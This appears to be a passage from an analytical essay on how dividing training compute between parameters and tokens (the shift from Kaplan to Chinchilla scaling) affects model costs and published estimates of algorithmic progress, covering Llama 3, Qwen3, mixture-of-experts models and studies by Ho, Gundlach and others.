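Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter. Training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3. With the refitted constants, the size term is 0.173 and the data term is 0.032, so most of the reducible loss comes from the model's limited size. A run with a better balance between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, using 34 billion parameters and about 640 billion tokens. Meta used 5.5 times that much compute to get a model less than a quarter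 of the size.

Llama 3 8B uses about 16 billion operations to process each token, compared with 68 billion for the 34-billion-parameter model. This saving equals the extra training compute once users have put about 11 trillion tokens through the smaller model, or about 31 billion tokens a day for a year.

The formula predicts that a model of intermediate size, with 12 billion parameters trained on 3.4 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss with only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Including 11 trillion tokens of use, it would need about 40 percent less total compute than either of the other two models. Llama 3 8B needs the least total compute of the three only after about 60 trillion tokens of use. Based on operation counts alone, a few hundred tokens per parameter is therefore fairly easy to justify, but nearly 2,000 requires very heavy use.

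Developers have other reasons to prefer small models. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a single consumer graphics card, while one with 34 billion usually needs more expensive hardware. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the developer pays for training and the users pay to run it. A smaller model can reach many more users, so the developer may accept a training cost that would look excessive if only training mattered.

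Other open models go further. The sizes and token counts in the next table come from *UberWeb*, and the last two columns use the refitted constants.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 5.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 8.6 |
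| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 34 |

By this measure, Qwen3-1.7B is further from the best training allocation than any of the models that supposedly followed the Kaplan rule. Its developers wanted the best model of that size rather than the best model for that budget, so the allocation was not wasteful.

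These ratios are very uncertain, partly because the models in the table were trained on 20 to 70 times as many tokens as the longest runs behind the loss formula, which used about 500 billion. The ratios also depend heavily on the choice of constants. With the original constants, the ratio falls from 5.5 to 2.0 for Llama 3 8B and from 10 to 3.0 for Qwen3-8B, because those constants imply that models should be trained on more text. The refit therefore reduces the penalty for too little text and increases the penalty for too small a model.

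Training models past the Chinchilla ratio makes it harder to estimate how much compute the Chinchilla paper saved the industry. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained past that ratio, so its developer did not get the saving in training compute, even if they knew the rule. The paper may still have helped by showing how much small models gain from more text, but that benefit reduces the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

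### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is harder to define for these models, because only the parameters active for a given token count toward compute. Trinity Large, an open model listed in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which is about 1,300 per active parameter but 43 per parameter overall.

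The best number of tokens per active parameter is higher for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model with N active parameters predicts as well as a dense model with kN parameters. The size term in the loss formula becomes A/(kN)^α, while compute is still 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. The loss from limited size is smaller, so the developer should move compute from parameters to tokens until the size and data terms balance again. With the refitted constants, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters rises as k^0.97, nearly in proportion to k.

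Public estimates of the ratio of tokens to parameters at the frontier are guesses. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov assumes about 60 tokens per active parameter for a model with one eighth of its parameters active. He had previously assumed 120. If the best ratio for a dense model is 20, a ratio of 60 corresponds to a k of about 3, so the model would perform like a dense model with three times its active parameter count. That is plausible for a network whose total parameter count is eight times its active count.

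Frontier models may have different shares of active parameters, and so different best ratios of training tokens to active parameters. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* puts the share at roughly one in eight for GPT-4 and one in 30 for Kimi K2, an open Chinese model. Trinity Large's share is close to Kimi K2's. Even if Trinity Large's best ratio were 100 tokens per active parameter, it would have been trained on 13 times the recommended text, so its developers probably also wanted a model that is cheap to run.

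Mixture-of-experts designs save compute separately from the rebalancing. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain over dense models at 10^22 FLOP, and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute. A recent model's lead over GPT-3 therefore can't be credited to the shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation just because the recent model has more tokens per parameter, since part of that higher ratio comes from the new design.

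Developers also keep training models they have already released, which raises the ratio again. Nesov suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic do this. Only some of the intermediate versions would be close to the best allocation, and the later ones would have been trained on too much text for their size. A finished model's token count may therefore be a poor guide to the rule its developers used to plan it.

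### Training budgets in 2026

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Jared Kaplan (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the second author of the 2020 scaling paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so 10^26 FLOP may be low for the industry.

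Anthropic's statement covers most models, not all, so the largest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the earlier Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per active parameter, a model with 450 billion would need 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement. But Nesov adjusted the size guess in light of that statement, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

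For 10^26 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a dense model of 34 trillion parameters trained on about 0.5 trillion tokens. The refitted formula gives about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. It is very unlikely that any developer would have built the larger model.

Training a model with 34 trillion parameters would have been possible. Gopher's parameters and optimizer state took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory, or about 10 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the larger model would need around 340 terabytes. A full group of Google's TPUv7 chips has about 1,770 terabytes, based on the chip count and memory figures in the discussion of *my picture of the present in ai*.

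Running the model would have been the larger problem. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 69 terabytes. The same discussion gives the memory of one of NVIDIA's recent server racks as 14 to 20 terabytes, so one copy would fill four or five racks. Each token would need about 34 times as many operations as in the 1-trillion-parameter model. A dense model uses as much compute in operation as it did in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for the Kaplan-rule model is only 1.5 trillion tokens.

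The largest real models are probably much smaller than the Kaplan rule implies. The commenter guesses that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, of which perhaps 800 billion are active for each token. The total is less than a third of the Kaplan rule's figure, and the active count is about a fortieth of it.

Developers would also have had a strong reason to question the rule long before reaching 10^26 FLOP. Half a trillion tokens is a seventieth of what the Qwen team used to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. With so much text unused, somebody would surely have tried training a smaller model for longer. Hoffmann and colleagues tried this when the largest training budgets were below 10^24 FLOP.

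Without the Chinchilla paper, developers could have gone on sizing models in several ways. The table applies five of them to a dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP and shows the gain from switching from each to the best allocation, calculated with the refitted constants.

| Allocation at 10^26 FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's ratio, 1.7 tokens per parameter | 3.1 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 1.6 |
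| Megatron-Turing NLG's ratio, 0.5 tokens per parameter | 5.7 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 2.8 |
| Kaplan rule with halved budget | 21 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 17 |
| Kaplan rule | 34 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 39 |
| 300 billion tokens, whatever the budget | 56 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 91 |

If the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays constant, the gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling barely changes with compute. GPT-3's ratio wastes about the same share of compute at 10^26 FLOP as at 3 × 10^23. The gain grows only if the ratio keeps falling as compute increases. The ratio falls under the Kaplan rule, and it falls faster if the amount of training text is fixed.

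The last row extends what most developers did in 2020 and 2021, which was to train on about 300 billion tokens, and it gives the largest gain. However, they kept to that amount only while budgets grew less than threefold, and Google trained PaLM on more text as soon as it had a much larger budget. Developers also had growing commercial reasons to keep models small enough to run. The first two rows are therefore a more realistic baseline than the last three, so the likely gain at 10^26 FLOP is between about 1.5 and 3. The gain would be somewhat higher if very large models trained on little text do worse than the formula predicts, and the Farseer runs are weak evidence that they do.

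## Statistical estimates of progress, and whether they include the rebalancing

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. It comes from a formula that treats parameters and training tokens as separate inputs. Dividing the same compute better between the two changes these inputs, so in principle the saving should not count toward the estimate. Many other estimates use only total training compute, so they include the saving.

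### The regression on 231 models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers. For 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the publication date, number of parameters, training dataset size and loss on at least one of three standard collections of text. More than half of these models are not transformers, and most of those non-transformers are recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one token at a time.

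The analysis starts from the Chinchilla loss formula and assumes that better methods have the same effect as more parameters and more data:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_N is 0.1, a model of a given size does as well as one about 10 percent larger would have done a year earlier. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

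Ho and colleagues gave A and B separate values for each text collection and left out the floor E because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. They compared about 90 versions of the model by predicting each result from a fit to all the others. Their preferred version explains about 91 percent of the variation in these predictions. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

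The fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. With parameters and data held constant, the parameter term falls by 0.4 percent a year and the data term by 3.6 percent. Dividing these rates by the exponents gives growth of about 6 percent a year in effective parameters and about 2.5-fold a year in effective data, so nearly all the estimated progress is in the use of data. However, neither yearly term differs significantly from zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, higher values for one yearly term tended to come with lower values for the other, so the combined rate is much better constrained than either part.

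Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this progress is equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. That figure appears to rest on a median halving time of 7.8 months from the ten best versions of the model, and it is very sensitive to the halving time. Nine years at 8.4 months would give about 7,400-fold, and the ends of the confidence interval would give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that they do not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

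### Where a better allocation enters the formula

Two hypothetical models show how the regression should treat the rebalancing. Suppose that in 2020 a developer trains a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, as was done for GPT-3. In 2022 another developer uses the same network design and the same kind of text to train a model with 41 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the second allocation reaches the same loss as the first with the least possible compute, 1.6 times less than the first needs.

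If the regression has the right exponents, N and D fully explain why the two losses are equal. The newer model's smaller size raises its loss by as much as its extra text lowers it. This leaves nothing for the yearly terms to explain, so estimated progress is zero. A method that records only loss and total compute would instead find a 1.6-fold saving in two years, or about 1.3-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues do not say whether their 22,000-fold total includes the rebalancing. The formula implies that the gain from rebalancing should come on top of that total, although they express the gain in months of algorithmic progress, which could suggest that it is part of the total. Gundlach and colleagues count the rebalancing as one component of progress, so their total measures something slightly different.

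One of the robustness checks supports this reading. Ho and colleagues calculated how much the loss falls when compute doubles and the developer divides it optimally. They then calculated that algorithmic progress takes 8.6 months to produce the same reduction. Because this calculation assumes optimal division, the progress it measures excludes gains from correcting a bad division.

The inference depends on the exponents, though, and the fitted ones are doubtful. With exponents of 0.068 and 0.040, moving from the first model to the second raises the size term by 10 percent and lowers the data term by less than 4 percent. If the two terms are equal at the start, the predicted loss rises by about 3 percent. The true loss has not changed, so the newer model does better than predicted from its size and data, and the yearly terms absorb the difference. At the fitted rates, that is about 1.7 years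 of progress, or a fivefold saving in compute. The estimated value of the rebalancing would then be about three times its real value.

Estimated progress could also come out too low. This happens if the size term makes up less than about 27 percent of the predicted loss, because the same exponents then predict an improvement from the switch. One pair of models would have little influence on a fit to a decade of models, and few models in a sample ending in 2023 could have followed the Chinchilla rule. The rebalancing therefore probably had a small effect on the 8.4-month estimate, but the direction of that effect is unclear. Ho and colleagues warn against using their exponents to decide how to divide compute.

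They also tried versions of the regression in which the exponents change over time, citing the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers as a reason to expect such changes. A version that allowed progress only through changing exponents predicted losses about as poorly as versions with no progress. However, the rebalancing changes how N and D grow with compute and leaves α and β unchanged. The regression has no term for that kind of change, so this result does not test the rebalancing.

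A smaller complication is that D is the size of the dataset in the main regression but the number of tokens processed in the Chinchilla formula. If a developer stops repeating a small dataset and trains once on a larger one, D rises in the regression even though compute stays the same, and the regression attributes any benefit to more data. Defining D as tokens processed gives a halving time of 9.1 months if models with an unknown number of passes over their data are assumed to have made one. Dropping those roughly 90 models gives 3.5 months, but with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months.

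### Methods that use only total compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the economic growth that remains after accounting for increases in labor and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise the improvement in AI that remains after accounting for increases in training compute. If compute is the only input counted, this remainder includes the rebalancing, along with better networks, better training text and anything else that changed.

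Ho and colleagues tested a regression of this kind. They replaced N and D with the single quantity 6ND and got halving times of one to five months. They rejected the result because the formula makes a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens equivalent to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. This matters in practice because the ratio of parameters to data in their sample spans more than five orders of magnitude. The prediction error was also about 15 times that of their preferred version. The shorter halving times therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the rebalancing.

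A simpler method is to pick an older model and see how much less compute later models need to match it. Ho and colleagues did this for three models and found that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. This method can include the rebalancing, but how much depends on how well the older model divided its compute.

Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Relative to Gopher, a halving time of 6.9 months means a sixfold saving in compute over 18 months. If the later models had fully corrected Gopher's allocation, about a factor of 2 of that saving would come from the correction, according to the refitted formula. The rest would amount to a halving time of about 11 months. GPT-2 did not have too little text, since it was trained on at least 19 tokens per parameter, but the saving relative to GPT-2 grew even faster.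 The rebalancing therefore cannot be the main reason these estimates are high.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the compute-only approach to test scores instead of loss. They combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a shared training recipe, average 0.168. Among frontier models, b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, this factor ranges from 1 to 50.

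N and D do not appear separately, so better allocation raises b and worse allocation lowers it. For example, Meta wanted a small model, so it trained Llama 3 8B with 5.5 times the minimum compute needed to reach its loss. That choice lowers the model's b even if its methods were excellent.

Allocation affects k too. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens each. The largest took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest, but its allocation is also much closer to the best one. By the refitted formula, loss falls as much from the smallest model to the largest as it would from a 260-fold increase in compute if both runs were well allocated. If capability follows loss, the family's k overstates the benefit of compute alone by about 40 percent. An overstated k makes algorithmic progress look too slow, which could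 partly offset any rebalancing included in b.

In an appendix, Ho, Denain and colleagues consider progress that raises k instead of b. The savings would then grow with compute, but they have too few frontier models at different scales to test this. Whether the rebalancing raises k depends on which allocation rule it replaces. Replacing GPT-3's fixed ratio of tokens to parameters saves nearly the same share of compute at every budget, so it would raise b. Replacing the strict Kaplan rule would raise k as well because, with the refitted constants, capability at very large budgets would rise with compute only a little more than half as fast under that rule as under the best allocation.

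The paper's other methods give very different rates. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the rate to between 2.7 and 3.5 times a year, because the estimate of k then includes some of the progress. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20 times a year, and matching models within narrow bands of capability gives from 2 to 400 times a year. This spread is far larger than any plausible effect of the rebalancing, so these figures cannot show how much the rebalancing contributed to the progress.

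### Selection bias

A regression that separates N and D can still be unreliable. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Ho and colleagues assume every developer has equally good methods at any given date. But some developers are ahead of others, and a developer's methods may influence how much data it uses.

If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to data, so it overestimates the exponent β and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the opposite happens. Whitfill proves this for a simplified formula with only a data term, then simulates it with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When true progress is 45 percent a year, the estimate is 16.5 percent if the correlation between data and method quality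 is 0.5, and 93 percent if it is −0.5. These figures depend on how much method quality varies between developers, which nobody has measured.

The spread of the Chinchilla rule could have created a positive correlation between the amount of training text and other improvements. Developers who learned of the rule early trained on more text, and they were probably also early to adopt other improvements. DeepMind, for example, switched to a better optimizer for Chinchilla. The regression would then attribute some of the benefit of these improvements to the extra text.

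Whitfill thinks the bias may instead make progress look too fast. Experiments that keep the methods constant put β at around 0.37, compared with the regression's 0.04. Because the rate of progress is the yearly term divided by β, the regression would overstate progress by a factor of about nine, as a first-pass estimate. In Epoch AI's essay, one of the study's authors calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

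The factor of nine is probably much too large, because the experimental exponent applies to part of the reducible loss, while the regression has no term for irreducible loss, so its exponent applies to part of the total loss. A fairer comparison is how much the total loss falls when the amount of text doubles. In the regression, it falls by about 1.4 percent if the two terms are about equal. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, it falls by 3.1 percent for a well-divided run at 10^20 FLOP and by 1.7 percent at 10^22. On this comparison, the regression understates the benefit of text by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3.

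Ho and colleagues fit a version with a floor, and the exponents barely changed. But the estimated floor was about zero for WikiText-103, so this version was nearly the same as the one without a floor. The selection problem exists either way, and it also affects regressions on total compute. Whitfill suggests avoiding it with experiments, or with data in which developers' compute use changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods.

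### Newer estimates

Most of the newer estimates use total compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) relate the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to their training compute (6ND), adjusting separately for developer and release period. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability.

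Two other studies measure something different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running models that reach a given score, adjusted for falling hardware prices. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What the method uses | Can it include the rebalancing? |
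|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | Total training compute | Yes, but the sample begins in late 2022 |
| MIRI | about 60× | Total training compute | Yes |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | Price of running the model | Yes, through smaller models |
| Gundlach, speedrun only | 1.6× | Compute at a fixed model size | No |
| Gundlach, with changes in data use | 2.2× | Speedrun plus replications of GPT-2 | Yes |

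The 3.5-fold yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is calculated from their 7.5-fold gain between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. Their sample starts more than six months after the Chinchilla paper, so developers had probably made most of the correction by then. Their coefficients show the whole gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is hard to reconcile with a steady yearly rate.

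The MIRI estimate is too high for the rebalancing to explain. Correcting GPT-3's or Megatron-Turing NLG's allocation reduces training compute once, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, while progress at a factor of 60 a year would save that much every six weeks to three months. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the post considers 60 an overestimate but thinks 3 is too low.

Estimates based on the price of running a model can give the rebalancing more weight than estimates based on training compute. In the two-model example, the newer model needs 1.6 times less training compute but 4.3 times fewer operations per token. Price-based estimates also count it as progress when developers train on more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B, whereas training-based estimates would count the extra compute as lost efficiency.

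The speedrun excludes the rebalancing because competitors cannot choose a larger or smaller model. Gundlach adds a factor of about 10 for changes in data use between GPT-2 and later replications, which raises the total gain over seven years from about 30-fold to 300-fold. This factor combines better text, fewer repeated passes and a better ratio of tokens to parameters, and the available records do not show how much each contributed. Gundlach notes that the adjustment brings the result closer to the 2.8-fold yearly rate of Ho and colleagues. But part of the adjustment comes from the better ratio, which their formula largely leaves out, so the agreement is less meaningful than it looks.

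One-time corrections also matter less when an estimate covers a longer period. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released about five years later. The newer model used the same training compute and scored much higher on MMLU, which suggests progress of 2 to 5 times a year. With the refitted constants, GPT-3's poor allocation accounts for a factor of about 1.6, or 10 percent a year over five years. Excluding this factor would lower the range to about 1.8 to 4.5 times a year.

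People who summarize this research rarely say which kind of estimate they are using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. That range matches the confidence interval that Ho and colleagues report, which converts to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. If the cited study is theirs, the figure largely excludes the rebalancing.

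*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one based on the price of running models and three based on training, and finds progress of about 2.5 times a year. The four include the regression by Ho and colleagues, which largely leaves out the rebalancing, and the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which counts it as progress. The pooled rate therefore includes only part of the rebalancing, and how much depends on the weight given to each estimate.

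## Rebuilding a decade of progress from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute was saved by individual changes in how developers trained language models, then multiply the savings. In the latest version of their paper, the total saving is 3,360-fold at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of 2023. The shift from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling contributes a factor of 3.7.

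The starting point is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard kind of recurrent network before the transformer. Three steps lead from there to a modern model:

| Step | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the logarithmic total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% | Small experiments, extrapolated and then adjusted by formula |
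| Rebalancing to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% | Formula only |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% | Small experiments and published estimates |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, rebalancing accounts for about a sixth of the total, because its 3.7-fold gain would have to be compounded a little over six times to reach 3,360-fold.

### From small experiments to a large total

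For the smaller improvements, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. One of the larger savings, a factor of 1.87, came from applying normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, before each block of the network instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer saved a factor of 1.67, and different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent.

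These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute from the LSTM to the modern transformer at this small scale, but the measured reduction was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues therefore scale down the smaller gains before including them in the total. The 2.6 in the table appears to combine a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, taken from other papers, with a factor of about 1.3 for everything else.

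The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with compute. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a power law to the lowest reducible loss at each level of compute. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the fitted lines gives a gain of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain is about 1,300 times for an older-style transformer that divides its compute well between parameters and tokens.

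### Why rebalancing does not change the total

Gundlach and colleagues split that figure of 1,300 into two steps, so it does not appear in the table. They never trained a model under the Kaplan rule. To get their "Kaplan Transformer", they divided the older-style transformer's efficiency by the closed form for the rebalancing gain, which is 3.7 at this budget. Dividing 1,300 by 3.7 gives the 352 for the first step, and the second step multiplies by 3.7 again.

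The total would therefore be 3,360 whether rebalancing were worth a factor of 2 or 10. With the refitted constants, the rebalancing gain at this budget is 2.3, so the first step becomes about 570 and rebalancing's share falls from 16 to 10 percent. Halving the Kaplan budget as well lowers the gain to about 1.5 and the share to 5 percent.

The reason is that the baseline LSTM also divides its compute well, although developers in 2012 had no scaling law to work from. Allocation gets worse in the first step, which uses the Kaplan rule, and becomes good again with the Chinchilla rule. The factor of 3.7 therefore only recovers a loss that the first step introduced, and allocation is no better at the end of the sequence than at the start.

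Experiments of this size could not have measured the rebalancing gain anyway, because the closed form gives a gain of only 1.07× at 10^18 FLOP, near the top of the team's training range.

### How the published figures changed

The total has changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues give 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. The first version has the same total for 2023 and a larger one for 2025.

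| Version and year described | Budget (FLOP) | LSTM to Kaplan-sized transformer | Rebalancing | All other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 725 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 6,930 |
| First version, 2025 | about 2 × 10^23 | 846 | nearly 10 | about 2.6 | 21,400 |
| Latest version, 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 352 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3,360 |

Between the first and latest versions, only the transformer's gain over the LSTM changed. The newer experiments include larger LSTMs, with up to 20.5 million parameters instead of 11.2 million. At the measured scales, the gap is slightly wider, 29-fold instead of 26-fold at the lower of the two loss thresholds. But it now grows more slowly with compute, and when extrapolated over more than five further orders of magnitude, this slower growth halves the estimated gain.

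The rebalancing figure is identical in both versions because both use the same formula and constants. It rises from 3.7 to nearly 10 only because the 2025 budget is larger. The first version's total of 21,400 is close to the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues extrapolated, but the two cover different periods. For the period up to 2023, the first version falls short by a factor of about 3 and the latest by 6.5.

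In the two rows for the first version, the gain from the LSTM to the Kaplan-sized transformer rises by only 17 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the rebalancing gain rises 2.6-fold. Rebalancing, a correction that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, therefore accounts for nearly nine tenths of the growth in the total on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because of how the formula divides the gains. A well-allocated transformer gains steadily on the LSTM as budgets grow, but a Kaplan-sized one loses more and more of that gain, and the formula assigns the difference to rebalancing.

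### Which budget counts as the frontier

The reconstruction's budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is far below what the largest models of 2023 used. GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra, all announced that year, each took more than 10^25 FLOP, at least 770 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

Gundlach and colleagues call their budget the "compute frontier", but they take it from a trend line through the models that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists as notable. A model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art, collecting more than 1,000 citations or attracting many users, and many such models are small. Epoch AI uses "frontier" only for models that were among the five with the most training compute when they came out. Its essay on the paper points out that the trend line reaches only about 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and 2025. Gundlach and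 colleagues acknowledge that following the best model at each date would give a steeper path.

The choice of compute budget largely determines the rebalancing gain but makes little difference to gains that are constant across scales. At 10^25 FLOP, the closed form gives a rebalancing gain of 46 with the original constants and 17 with the refitted ones, instead of 3.7 and 2.3. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would also be larger. Extending the total gain to 10^25 FLOP at the 63 percent a year that Gundlach and colleagues report gives roughly 33,000-fold. Rebalancing would then account for about 37 percent of the total on a log scale, or 27 percent with the refitted constants.

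The makers of GPT-4 did not necessarily save that much, because the figure assumes they would otherwise have followed the Kaplan rule, which Google had already departed from with PaLM. A typical notable model in 2023 also had little to gain from rebalancing if its developers had copied the proportions of an earlier model of similar size. Using the larger budget makes the calculation more relevant to frontier models, but also more hypothetical.

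The saving from rebalancing also depends on which model is assumed to have the budget. Gundlach and colleagues evaluate every gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and multiply them. Their factor of 3.7 for rebalancing is correct if the Kaplan-sized transformer has that budget. If the LSTM has it, the Kaplan-sized transformer that matches it needs 352 times less compute, or about 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and rebalancing then saves only a factor of 1.1. To chain the gains strictly, one would evaluate each at the budget left over from the step before. The credit rebalancing gets therefore depends partly on a budget convention unrelated to how models learn.

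### Progress relative to different baselines

The rate of progress depends on the baseline even more than the total does. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but with identical methods. Even without any new discoveries, efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM with the same budget, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. Efficiency doesn't grow relative to an ordinary dense transformer, because the gain is always a factor of 2.

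The same happens with rebalancing. Suppose a developer adopts the Chinchilla rule in 2023 and changes nothing else, while compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table uses the closed form with the original constants.

| Year | Budget (FLOP) | Gain over a Kaplan-sized transformer | Growth since the previous year | Gain over a Chinchilla-sized transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
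| 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | | 1 |
| 2024 | 5.3 × 10^22 | 5.8 | 1.6-fold | 1 |
| 2025 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 9.7 | 1.7-fold | 1 |
| 2026 | 9.0 × 10^23 | 17 | 1.7-fold | 1 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 30 | 1.8-fold | 1 |

A researcher who compares each year's model with a Kaplan-sized transformer would find that efficiency improves by 60 to 80 percent a year, but would find no improvement if the comparison were with a Chinchilla-sized transformer. Both calculations are correct. The first measures how much worse Kaplan's abandoned rule would have become, and the second measures whether the developer has found anything better since.

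The apparent rate keeps rising toward a limit where the gain grows as C^0.51, which means it about doubles every year when budgets grow 4.1-fold a year. With the refitted constants, the rate is lower, about 1.4-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the limit. The largest models would approach the limit sooner because their budgets are larger and grow somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the gain with the original constants would roughly double in the first year for a frontier developer starting at 10^25 FLOP.

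The rate of 1.6-fold a year, which halves the compute needed about every 18 months, comes entirely from larger training budgets. It is a respectable pace for a research field, so it is easy to mistake for a steady flow of ideas. The rate also requires a baseline that divides compute between parameters and tokens less efficiently as budgets grow. Relative to a transformer with GPT-3's fixed ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, rebalancing reduces the compute needed by about 1.6-fold at any budget, so it would appear as progress only in the year of the switch.

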